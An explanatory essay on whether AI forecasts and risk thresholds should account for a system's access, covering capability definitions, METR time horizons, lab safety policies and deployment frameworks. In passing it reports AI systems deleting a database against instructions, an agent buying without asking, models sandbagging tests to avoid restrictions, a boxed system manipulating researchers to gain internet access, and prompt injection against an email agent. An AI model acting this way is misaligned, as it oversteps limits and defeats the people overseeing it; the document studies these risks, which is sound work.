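# Should AI timelines and risk thresholds depend on what a system is allowed to access?

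## What access means and how it differs from capability

An AI system's capability is what it is able to do. Its access is the tools, networks, accounts and machines people let it reach, and the rules on how it may use them. Forecasts of AI progress mostly concern capability, and so do most of the thresholds at which AI companies promise extra safeguards. But the harm or benefit a system produces also depends on its access, and there is no settled view on how to account for that. One approach is to base forecasts and thresholds on capability alone. Another is to tie each forecast or threshold to a stated level of access, and a third is to forecast capability and access together.

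### One agent at four levels of access

A company might ask a coding agent, a language model set up to work on software in repeated steps, to fix a fault in its billing program.

With text-only access, the agent reads what an engineer pastes into a chat window and replies with a proposed fix. The engineer has to copy the fix into the program, run it and report what happened. Suppose the company moves the agent into a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with a copy of the program and no network connection. The agent can now run its own fix, read the error messages and try again, and if the isolation works, nothing it does touches the real program. At the next level, the sandbox can reach a list of approved websites. The agent can look up documentation and download software packages, but data can also leave the sandbox. At the last level, the company gives the agent live credentials,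 meaning the passwords and keys to the billing servers. The agent can then install the fix itself, but it can also charge the wrong customers or delete their records.

The model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds, are identical throughout, but what the agent can bring about changes with its access. Its success at the task probably rises most when it gets the sandbox, because it can then see whether its fix works. Live credentials don't make it better at programming, but they add most of the potential damage.

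Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cite a real case in which an AI system deleted an entire database after being told not to modify the code. A text-only system could have written the same deletion command, but somebody else would have had to run it.

### Models, systems and their surroundings

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2024), also from Apollo Research, distinguishes a model from a system. A model is the trained network, meaning its weights and architecture. A system is the model plus whatever else shapes its output, including the standing instructions placed before a user's request and any database the model consults. These additions matter for safety because language models can learn from the text they are given without any change to their weights. For example, a model with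 no skill at hacking may acquire some if its instructions include the manual for a hacking tool.

The software that turns a model into an agent is called its scaffold or harness. It passes the model's output to tools, feeds back the results, and may keep notes between steps. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, uses "harness" for the part that runs the loop of planning, acting and observing, and "scaffold" for the part that supplies particular tools and modules. It also uses "agent" only for systems with such a loop, so the text-only version of the billing agent would not strictly qualify.

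An affordance is a resource or channel through which a system can affect the world, such as an internet connection, a program that runs code, or a robot arm. The robot arm is also an actuator, which is equipment or an interface that turns a system's output into physical change. A permission authorises a system to use an affordance in a given way. In an example from Stix and colleagues, a system can open a social media site and read the posts but is not permitted to publish any. Conversely, a system with permission to publish cannot use that permission if it cannot open the site.

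Limits on what an agent may do vary in how firmly they are enforced. An instruction not to touch the code relies on the agent to obey it, and the deleted database shows that this can fail. Software can also enforce the limit. *Agentao* (2026) describes a harness that checks each tool call against one of several permission modes. In read-only mode, the agent can search and inspect but change nothing. In the mode for work on a single project, it can edit files, must ask before broad use of the command line or the network, and cannot run destructive commands. Full access allows ordinary operations but keeps checks on high-risk ones. These modes resemble the four levels above, but they mainly change which calls the harness allows, rather than which tools are present.

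How often the agent must stop and ask is also a separate setting. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to work without its user, and shows that a developer can vary it without changing the model, tools or operating environment. Two companies could give the billing agent the same credentials, but one could require an engineer to approve every change while the other requires no approval.

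The last term, deployment context, means the use and setting of a system. Stix and colleagues compare a system that transliterates archive documents for a military with one that works inside the same military's targeting system, where a malfunction could kill people. Their framework consists of deployment context, affordances and permissions, and is meant to limit risk without first settling which capabilities are dangerous.

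Scaffolds make it harder to separate what a system can do (capability) from what it has to do it with (access). Reid and colleagues note that some scaffolds expand the actions a model can take, while others, such as memory and planning modules, get better performance out of it. Many additions do both. A browsing tool usually comes with instructions on how to browse, so installing it changes both the system's access and its skill. Comparing performance before and after won't show which change made the difference.

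### Absolute, contextual and reachable capability

Sharkey and colleagues address part of this problem by distinguishing three kinds of capability. A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any hypothetical set of affordances. Its contextual capabilities are what it can do with the affordances it currently has. Its reachable capabilities are its contextual capabilities plus what it could do with further affordances it could eventually obtain from its current situation.

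Let B(a) be the set of things a system can do when it has affordances a, and let a₀ be the affordances it has now. Contextual capability is B(a₀). Reachable capability is the union of B(a) over every a the system could get to from a₀, including a₀ itself. Absolute capability is the union of B(a) over every possible a. Contextual capability is therefore a subset of reachable capability, which is a subset of absolute capability.

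A model may have the skill to browse the web but be unable to because nobody has connected it to the internet. Browsing is then an absolute capability but not a contextual one. A system such as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when the framework appeared, might fail to add two six-digit numbers unaided, but given a web browser, it could find a calculator page and get the answer. Adding the numbers is then a reachable capability rather than a contextual one.

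The addition example also shows a gap in the definition of reachable capability, which sets no limit on how many steps or how much time a system may take to gain a new affordance. A calculator one click away counts as reachable, and so would a rented server that an agent could obtain after a month of earning money online. This hardly matters for a weak system, but a strong system's reachable capability could extend much of the way to its absolute capability. Anyone who wants to measure reachable capability therefore has to choose a time limit.

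For the billing agent, absolute capability is the same at all four levels, provided its instructions and reference material stay the same. The other two change:

| Access | What the agent can do now | What it could reach from there |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Write a fix and explain it | Whatever a person does on its advice, including giving it more access |
| Sandbox, no network | Run and test the fix on a copy | Anything it can do with programs it writes for itself; more if the isolation has a flaw |
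| Sandbox, approved websites | Read documentation and download packages as well | Services those sites offer, such as a calculator or a place to post text |
| Live credentials | Change the billing program and its data | Other systems whose keys are stored on those servers; new accounts and more computing power |

An agent that cannot add six-digit numbers without running code can still add them in a sandbox with no network access by writing a one-line program.

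The first row's right-hand cell carries more risk than it appears to. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a dangerous system whose only contact with the world is a terminal through which it exchanges text with researchers. If it is capable enough, it may manipulate them into connecting it to the internet. It can do little now, but its own ability could gain it much more access. So although they draw absolute capability and affordances as independent axes, they expect the two to become correlated at high levels of capability. Very capable systems are more attractive to thieves and better able to copy themselves out of a company's control, and either theft or escape would give them affordances that nobody meant to grant.

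A successful test proves that a behaviour is among a system's absolute capabilities, but a system that fails might have succeeded with another tool, another prompt or more elicitation, which is what testers call trying to draw out the most a model can do. A measured capability is therefore a lower bound, and it is always measured with a particular set of tools.

These definitions are part of a causal chain that Sharkey and colleagues trace backwards from the harm an auditor wants to prevent. A system affects the world through its behaviour, which depends on the affordances available to it and on its absolute capabilities and propensities, or tendencies to do one thing over another. For example, GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, could write harmful text, as users showed when they got round its training, but it usually refused. Capabilities and propensities come from mechanisms inside the trained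 network, which are formed by learning from data using computing power. Decisions about security, deployment, the design of training runs and the governance of the institutions involved affect several links in this chain.

Affordances come near the harm end of this chain, and people can change them without retraining the model. Training can also change a model's capabilities while its affordances stay the same. A model training on a fixed body of text can only predict that text, but its absolute capabilities may be growing fast. That growth affects the world only later, when someone gives the model more affordances.

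### What a system may touch and who may use it

"Access" also commonly means the right of a person or company to use a model. Sharkey and colleagues count this among a system's affordances, as part of how widely the system is distributed. They have a reason for this, since a system that can explain how to build a biological weapon becomes far more dangerous once its developer publishes the weights, even though the system itself is unchanged. It still helps to separate the two meanings because they involve different controls, such as a sandbox to limit what a system can reach and identity checks to limit who can give it instructions.

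Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, now sells the same underlying model under two names with different access rules, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. When Anthropic launched the first such pair in June 2026, Fable 5 passed queries on some topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the older model lacked the reasoning ability to carry out the high-risk requests.

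On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research by agents, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos, and attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. This small gap is weak evidence of how much the products differ in the areas the safeguards are meant to cover. For the cybersecurity tests, the same page reports figures for Mythos 5.2 but not for Fable 5.2. The two products share one set of weights but differ in contextual capability, as defined above, and who a person is determines which one they get.

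None of this determines what the model is allowed to access. A vetted security firm could run Mythos in a sandbox with no network access, while a hobbyist gives Fable the password to an email account and a credit card. The firm has the less restricted model, but the hobbyist's agent has more ways to affect the world.

### Timelines, thresholds and three forecast questions

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some milestone, often given as a probability for each year. A risk threshold is a level fixed in advance at which a developer or regulator must add safeguards or hold a system back. Both require a choice of what to measure, and that choice varies. Stix and colleagues quote two company thresholds, as they stood in 2025, for AI that does AI research. Anthropic's is a capability threshold, met if a model has the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher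 at the company. Google DeepMind's is met if a model "has been used to accelerate AI development", resulting in progress substantially faster than the historical rate. This is closer to a usage threshold, which depends on what people do with a system or let it access, so a model that nobody could use would never cross it.

Timelines carry the same ambiguity. "When will AI maintain a company's billing software?" could mean any of three things:

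- When could a system do the task, if it had suitable tools?
- When will companies use it for the task?
- When will the effects appear, in staffing, prices or the number of failures?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), treats ability, use and effects separately. It reported that agents could reliably complete coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier; newer models have since gone well past that. It also reported that at least 700 million people used AI each week, including more than half the population in some countries but probably under 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A separate chapter covers effects on the labour market. Use varied at least fivefold between places even though the same models were on offer, so a date for ability cannot simply stand in for a date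 for use.

Access affects each question differently. Any answer to the first question assumes some set of tools, even if the forecaster doesn't name them. Answering the second largely means forecasting access, since a company that uses an agent to maintain its billing program has to give the agent access to that program. Reliability also matters a great deal to the second question. Reid and colleagues observe that agents do best in software, where a machine can check the result, and struggle in fields like law, where a qualified practitioner has to check it. Answering the third question requires answers to the first two and an estimate of how much damage or saving follows from each use.

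The three dates don't have to fall in that order, either. A company can give an agent its credentials before the agent is reliable enough to use them safely, and the first effect can then be a deleted database.

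## The case for using capability alone

A developer could base its thresholds only on a model's absolute capability, meaning what the model could do if somebody gave it access to everything. If the model couldn't cause a catastrophe even then, no combination of tools and permissions would enable it to, so the developer doesn't need to predict what its customers will connect the model to. Showing that a model is harmless with its present access gives much less assurance, because somebody can change that access.

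An engineer can widen a system's access in minutes, for example by editing a configuration file to move the billing agent from a sandbox to live credentials. A developer that discovers it needs better protection against theft, or a filter that reliably blocks requests about weapons, will probably need months to design, build and test it. Even testing the model takes longer than changing its access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that one of its evaluations typically takes at least one to two weeks. If a developer starts on safeguards only when access widens, the system runs without them until they are ready.

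The developer may also lose control of access. Anyone who steals a model's weights, or downloads them after the developer publishes them, can run the model with whatever tools they like. A threshold tied to the developer's own sandbox would cover only the copy inside that sandbox. Of the 12 company policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), 11 cover the security of weights, while nine have capability thresholds. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that China could probably steal the training recipe for an AI able to replace human AI researchers, and maybe its weights too.

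Even if no one steals the model, many people decide separately what it can access. Suppose 5,000 companies use a model, and each has a one in a thousand chance of giving it dangerous access this year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999^5000, or about 99%. Careful behavior by most deployers therefore does little to prevent a harm that needs only one careless or malicious deployer, such as the release of a pathogen. This part of the argument is weaker for harms that add up across deployers, such as wrongly charged customers, because most deployers being careful greatly reduces the total.

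Testing for capability also gives earlier warning, because a developer can find a danger during training, before anyone connects the model to anything. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that delaying deployment creates an overhang, which is unused capability that can take effect suddenly when the delay ends. Tight permissions could also create an overhang. If companies kept ever more capable agents in sandboxes for two years and then relaxed the rules within a few months, two years of harmless operation would be poor evidence of what would happen afterwards.

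The case for using capability alone depends on finding out what the model can do. A failed test can't prove that an ability is absent, so testers have to give the model the best tools a determined user could get. Without such elicitation, there is much less reason to consider a capability threshold the cautious choice. Only seven of the 12 policies in METR's survey cover elicitation.

### Capability as a stand-in for risk

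In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) recommend capability thresholds for practical reasons, although they think limits on risk itself are better in principle. They define a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A threshold for AI might cap, in percentage points, how much a model may increase the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage.

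A limit on the risk of harm applies directly to what society cares about. It also puts different dangers in the same units, which helps a company avoid accidentally being strict about biology and lax about hacking. If the company sets the limit in advance, it is harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. And since access changes the likelihood of harm, a good risk estimate would already take access into account.

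Nobody can produce good risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues list several reasons: there are few past incidents to learn from, the worst events are rare, and researchers understand little about why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence on malicious actors. A company that must stay under a risk limit has an incentive to produce low estimates.

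Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is much easier to measure, and a developer knows it early. But it is a cruder guide to harm than capability is, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter. Their procedure for the main decisions runs as follows:

1. The company decides how much risk of each type is acceptable.
2. It builds risk models, which trace the paths from a capability to a harm.
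3. It uses these to find the level of capability at which risk would exceed the limit without further safeguards.
4. It makes that level the capability threshold, and relies mainly on capability tests from then on.

They would let the risk estimates inform the third step without dictating the result.

This argument rests on the claims that risk estimates are unreliable and that capability tests are much less uncertain. The first claim still holds. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that there is no consensus on what the state of the art is. The methods used for nuclear plants and spacecraft rely on engineers being able to list most of the ways a system might fail, which they can't do for a general-purpose AI working in an open-ended environment. One newer proposal estimates risk scenario by scenario,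 and another uses Bayesian networks, which represent how the probability of each step in, say, a cyberattack depends on the steps before it. Both still face many open questions. Jackson and colleagues also want risk models to cover whole systems, including tools, scaffolds and interfaces, so any progress in risk modeling would bring access back into the estimate.

The second claim has weakened since 2024. METR's work on time horizons, probably the most widely used measure of what AI agents can do, shows why.

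### The time horizon and its latest values

A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that METR predicts the model will complete half the time. It measures the difficulty of the tasks. A model with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours, and it is typically several times faster than a person on tasks it completes.

To estimate it, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then combines the model with a scaffold, adjusts the setup on a small set of tasks, and runs the agent six times on each task in a larger set. Finally it fits a logistic curve to the results. If t is the human time for a task, the predicted chance of success is

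p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b ln t)),

where a and b are numbers fitted to that agent. The chance is one half when a = b ln t, so the 50% horizon is e^(a/b). The 80% horizon is e^((a − ln 4)/b), which is shorter.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) reports that frontier models such as OpenAI's o3 can complete software tasks that take people around 110 minutes. This time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. In November 2026, METR published a new version of the test with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models including GPT-6 Astra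 can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, the horizon grows about tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold when it doubled every seven months.

The trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in human times as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28–47%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), which used 228 tasks and 26 AIs, found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between about two and 30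 minutes of human time. Raising a horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The uncertainty is largest for the best models, which also matter most for thresholds. Cotra reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The interval is wide because the test had few long tasks, and the human completion times for many of those were guesses. By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours with those tasks were unreliable. Its November update adds longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still say in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Part of the difficulty is that much research work cannot be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated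 Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff judged none of them useful.

This uncertainty is less of a problem when a capability threshold is used to trigger safeguards than when it is used to show that a model doesn't need them. Opus 4.6 would have crossed a four-hour threshold even at the bottom of the confidence interval, but these results could not have shown that it was below a 24-hour threshold. Koessler and colleagues' second claim therefore holds for thresholds that a model has clearly passed, but it is doubtful near the frontier, where a company wants to know whether it can go ahead without more protection.

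The time horizon also depends on what the model can access during testing. The scaffold gives the model its tools, and the human testers generally get the same instructions and affordances as the AI. The time horizon is therefore a contextual capability, and a different scaffold could change it.

### Access in published timelines

METR fixes what systems can access when it measures their time horizons, so a forecast of the time horizon can be clear without specifying access. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. By March, that forecast already seemed much too conservative to Cotra. People may dispute the measurement, but they don't have to work out which tools the forecast assumed.

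Forecasts of larger milestones are harder to read in this way. The AI Futures Project defines its milestones by the choices a company would make:

| Milestone | Definition | Access it presupposes |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than give up AI for coding | The company's code, and the means to run and change it |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely only on AI researchers than have the best human researchers with no AI | Research code and results, and computing power for experiments |
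| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | Unclear; at least the software and information that the experts use |

The definitions don't mention access, so the right-hand column is inferred. But it is hard to see how a company could prefer AI researchers to human ones unless it let the AIs run experiments. The forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher has one explicit condition, "no substantial deliberate slowdown". This concerns the pace of development, but it could also cover a decision to restrict what AI agents may do inside a lab, although it doesn't mention such a decision.

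The group's original model used METR's time horizon to help estimate how much effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) an Automated Coder would need. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for that milestone from late 2029 to mid 2028. One reason was that the horizon was doubling faster than the group had thought. Another was that Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

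That second change is large for one made by judgment, and the group recognised this weakness. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to use coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. If engineers work U times as fast with AI, they estimate how long U − 1 takes to double, and extend that trend until U reaches the level expected of an Automated Coder. They also consider using AI companies' revenue.

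In November the forecast shifted again, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times as fast, and guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues estimated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Their earlier model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November 2026, even on its most aggressive settings. They now all think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

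Uplift, revenue and the pace of research all depend on what companies let AI do. If Anthropic's agents became more useful during 2026 partly because staff gave them access to more code and computing power and required fewer approvals, a forecaster who extends the trend is extrapolating access as well as capability. This may make the predicted dates more accurate, but the forecast is no longer about capability alone, and it could go wrong if access stops widening.

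Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark trends have already diverged far from actual use. At 80% success, the time horizons Naam infers for current models are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reports for work inside the company, and 41 times as long as Google's. Access may explain some of that gap, but there are other reasons. The longer horizons are estimates based on a general capability score, and METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most real work and that agents do worse on messy ones. The gap is a good reason not to treat a forecast of when AI will be able to do something as a forecast of when people will use it for that. It is less useful for setting a risk threshold, because there a company wants to know what the model could do under favourable conditions.

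### Limits on capability before release

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits that would apply before a model has any tools or users. Labs would adopt common limits, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it does so.

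Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomes the idea, publishes Anthropic's own loss curve and calls loss an excellent research tool, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code through feedback on their attempts. According to Kaplan's figures, as given in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a falling limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, first. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*,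 attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3, whose losses were also about equal, to reinforcement learning.

Kaplan also thinks that labs could easily game the measure by changing training in ways that worsen the loss without making the model weaker. Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example: a model that never produces the letter Z would have an infinite loss but could still be extremely capable. A limit on pretraining would also push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

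In addition to loss, Kaplan would therefore track overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Larsen and colleagues share several of these worries but would still support the limit on loss as proposed if a reasonable third party judged compliance. They expect that labs could improve an imperfect standard over time, and they think a temporary slowdown would be worthwhile.

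Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning could also apply to capability thresholds, because a limit on loss misses what later training adds to a model, and a limit on tested capability can miss what tools and permissions add after that. Defenders of capability thresholds can reasonably reply that a developer does the reinforcement learning itself and can test the result before release, while its customers later decide much of the access, often without telling the developer. Tested capability is therefore the last thing the developer can measure while it still has full control of the model. Among Kaplan's measures, the speed of AI research is an exception because it depends on the access the developer gives its own agents.

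### Possible harm and likely harm

The main objection to using capability alone is that a harm can be possible without being at all likely. Aviation regulators, for example, let airliners fly even though a crash is possible, and limit how probable one may be. Koessler and colleagues raise this objection themselves, writing in 2024 that companies setting thresholds seemed to focus mostly on whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, without also considering how likely that was. This can make thresholds too strict, because other things may prevent the harm. For example, malicious people may not have access to the model, or society may have improved its defences.

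A company might run a frontier model in a sandbox with no network connection, use it only to sort its own archive, and have a few trusted employees read the output. The model might know enough biology to pass a dangerous threshold. If its developer must then apply the same safeguards everywhere, the company faces refused requests, delays or higher prices, and gets little protection in return. The burden would be greater still if the developer had to withhold the model entirely.

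How much this matters depends on the size of the possible harm. Suppose a set of safeguards costs $50 million and would prevent a harm of $100 billion. They are worth the money, on average, if the chance of that harm without them is greater than one in 2,000. With thousands of deployers and some risk of theft, a developer would struggle to show that the chance was lower. Such safeguards affected a small share of sessions at the launch of Fable 5, which suggests that they may burden ordinary users fairly little. It therefore seems reasonable to accept many false alarms when guarding against biological weapons or large cyberattacks. The same reasoning does not support strict safeguards against billing errors, which cost less and which a company can usually reverse.

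A capability threshold also doesn't have to require the same response in every case. Under Koessler and colleagues' definition, a developer may proceed above the threshold once it has adequate safety measures, and a sandbox could be one of them. Capability would then determine when a developer must act, and access would affect what it must do. This answers much of the objection, but the developer must now show that the sandbox works and that nobody will loosen it, and capability thresholds were meant to avoid relying on those assumptions.

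Koessler and colleagues propose using a risk model to help set the threshold, which would account for likelihood at an earlier stage. But any such model includes a guess about how people will use the AI. If a company assumes that most customers will keep their agents in sandboxes, and those customers later give the agents live credentials, its threshold will be too high. Repeating the capability tests won't reveal the error, because the AI itself hasn't changed.

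## The case for conditioning on access

A developer can attach each forecast or threshold to a stated level of access, such as one company inbox and no internet connection, instead of guessing how customers will use the model. Each claim about what the model might do then applies only to that level of access. If somebody later widens the access, the claim no longer applies and the developer has to assess the system again.

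Limits on access can also work where training fails. Stix and colleagues mention a user who asked Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, just to find the cheapest option for a purchase. Operator bought it, although OpenAI had trained it to ask before buying anything. It could not have done so without access to payment details.

Their main concern is loss of control, a much larger kind of failure. Bengio and colleagues define it as one or more AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Stix and colleagues reserve the term for events that cost at least about $1.4 billion, a threshold they took from a US government assessment of national risks and adjusted for inflation. They therefore don't count Operator's purchase, or even the deleted database.

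### Disagreements about dangerous capabilities

Stix and colleagues accept that a framework based on capabilities and propensities would be ideal, but they doubt that policymakers can use one yet, because researchers don't agree on which capabilities a system would need to cause a loss of control. The International AI Safety Report and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI both list deception, self-replication, AI research and a system's awareness of its own situation. But the safety report adds hacking, persuasion and theory of mind (the ability to infer what people believe), while the code adds tendencies such as seeking power and resisting changes to goals.

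Researchers also disagree about what each capability consists of. Autonomous replication and adaptation, for example, roughly means that a system can keep itself running on computers it has obtained. Some researchers think this is dangerous only if the system can also copy itself, but others disagree. The categories keep changing too. In 2024, Google DeepMind's researchers grouped deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, with other kinds of deception and persuasion. A year later, they treated it as a separate category with its own subcategories.

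Even if everyone agreed on a list of dangerous capabilities, nobody would know how much of each is too much. Companies' thresholds for AI research don't refer to loss of control, and they differ in what they measure. Companies also set thresholds one capability at a time, but a system that falls just short on both hacking and deception might still be dangerous because it can combine them.

Some of this disagreement matters less than it seems, because two committees can label the same worry differently, and a cautious developer can pick a low threshold without waiting for consensus. The problem of combined capabilities is harder to dismiss. Capability tests have also become less trustworthy. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly identify test prompts as tests, and that in some experiments they scored lower when told that high scores would lead to restrictions. Checks on access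 don't have this problem, because a company can check which passwords its agent holds without relying on the agent's cooperation.

### Deployment context, affordances and permissions

Stix and colleagues instead start with the job the system will do and where it will do it. They call a deployment context high-stakes if a malfunction would probably have severe effects and the setting is so complex, or leaves so little time to respond, that one failure could set off others before anyone can intervene. Their examples are critical infrastructure, the military, and AI research and development.

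They drew the first two examples from a review of 130 works, in which they found 40 loss-of-control scenarios. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate a cost, and of these, two took place in critical infrastructure and two in the military. This is thin evidence, since the scenarios are mostly imagined and reflect where researchers have looked for danger. Few people would call a power grid low-stakes, so the thin evidence hardly matters there, but it makes the list a poor guide to contexts that nobody has written about.

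After describing the context, the deployer asks whether a failure could spread to connected systems, including those that don't use AI. It should reject the deployment if the remaining risks outweigh the benefits. Stix and colleagues would refuse a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, regardless of the benefits and safeguards.

The deployer then goes through each affordance and permission the system would have:

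- Does the system need it for this task? If not, the deployer should withhold it.
- What could the system do with it, including things nobody intends?
- Could narrower permissions prevent the worst of those actions while leaving the affordance in place?
- How much human oversight would be lost? An agent with permission to run any code on a machine can do so without its user knowing.
- Could the system manipulate people into giving it more access?

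The order isn't strict, because one affordance can change the context. An assistant that schedules hospital appointments may be fairly low-stakes until someone lets it change prescriptions. Stix and colleagues therefore want deployers to repeat the exercise at set intervals and whenever the risk changes, such as when a more capable model replaces the old one.

Answering these questions still requires some knowledge of the system's capabilities. Without it, a deployer can't say what the system would do with an affordance or whether it could manipulate its users. Listing the possible actions is feasible for access to a calendar, but not for a tool that runs arbitrary code. The advantage of conditioning on access is that a deployer that doesn't know the answer can withhold the affordance today, while a developer that is unsure about a capability can't easily remove it from the model.

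It is also not always clear who should ask what a system can access. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), a paper on agents that operate ordinary software, divides control among several groups. Developers train the model, deployment teams connect it to tools and accounts, users approve its actions, and others maintain the plugins and registries that can give it new functions after release. The paper warns that careful training may not make a deployment with broad permissions safe. By the same reasoning, a careful deployment team may not be enough if users install any plugin they like.

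### An email agent and a power grid

Stix and colleagues work through the example of an agent that summarises and answers a user's email. They assume that the context is not high-stakes, so a malfunction might unsubscribe the user from a newsletter or arrange an unwanted meeting. The proposed agent can send and receive email, read the calendar, and use the internet and the user's files. It has permission to read, send and delete messages and to download attachments. They suggest the following changes:

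| Proposed access | Problem | Narrower alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Use the internet | Not needed to answer email, and carries large risks | Remove it; the user supplies missing information |
| Delete messages | The user may be unable to recover them | Archive messages instead |
| Use the user's files | The agent could attach a confidential file | One folder that only the user can add to, or user approval before sending |
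| Read the whole inbox | The agent could pass one person's information to another | Show it only the current email thread |
| Read the calendar | The agent could reveal private appointments | Show it only which times are free |
| Download attachments | The files could contain malware | Allow only small files of safer types, or none |

The first two changes inconvenience the user very little. Other changes make the agent less useful, since an agent that sees only the current thread can't check what the user promised the same person last month. Stix and colleagues leave the deployer to decide whether to accept that tradeoff.

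Their example excludes deliberate attacks, such as a message containing hidden instructions that hijack the agent. This is a large omission for an inbox, because anyone who knows the address can send the agent text. Removing the internet connection also restricts the agent less than it appears to, because an agent that can send email can still ask somebody to look something up, or forward a link that resets the user's password. The agent can therefore do much more than the table suggests, and requiring the user to approve each outgoing message is probably the most valuable restriction.

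An electricity company could use the same model. If the model only answers customers' questions, most of the table still applies. But if it can open and close switches on the grid, a mistake could cut off power before an engineer has time to react. Stix and colleagues estimate a cost of about $2.3 trillion for a scenario in which 5–15% of electricity demand in the US and EU goes unmet for three months.

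Under their framework, the company might let the agent read the grid's sensors but not operate its switches, which are actuators. An engineer would decide whether to follow the agent's advice. This protects the grid only if the engineer has the time and knowledge to disagree.

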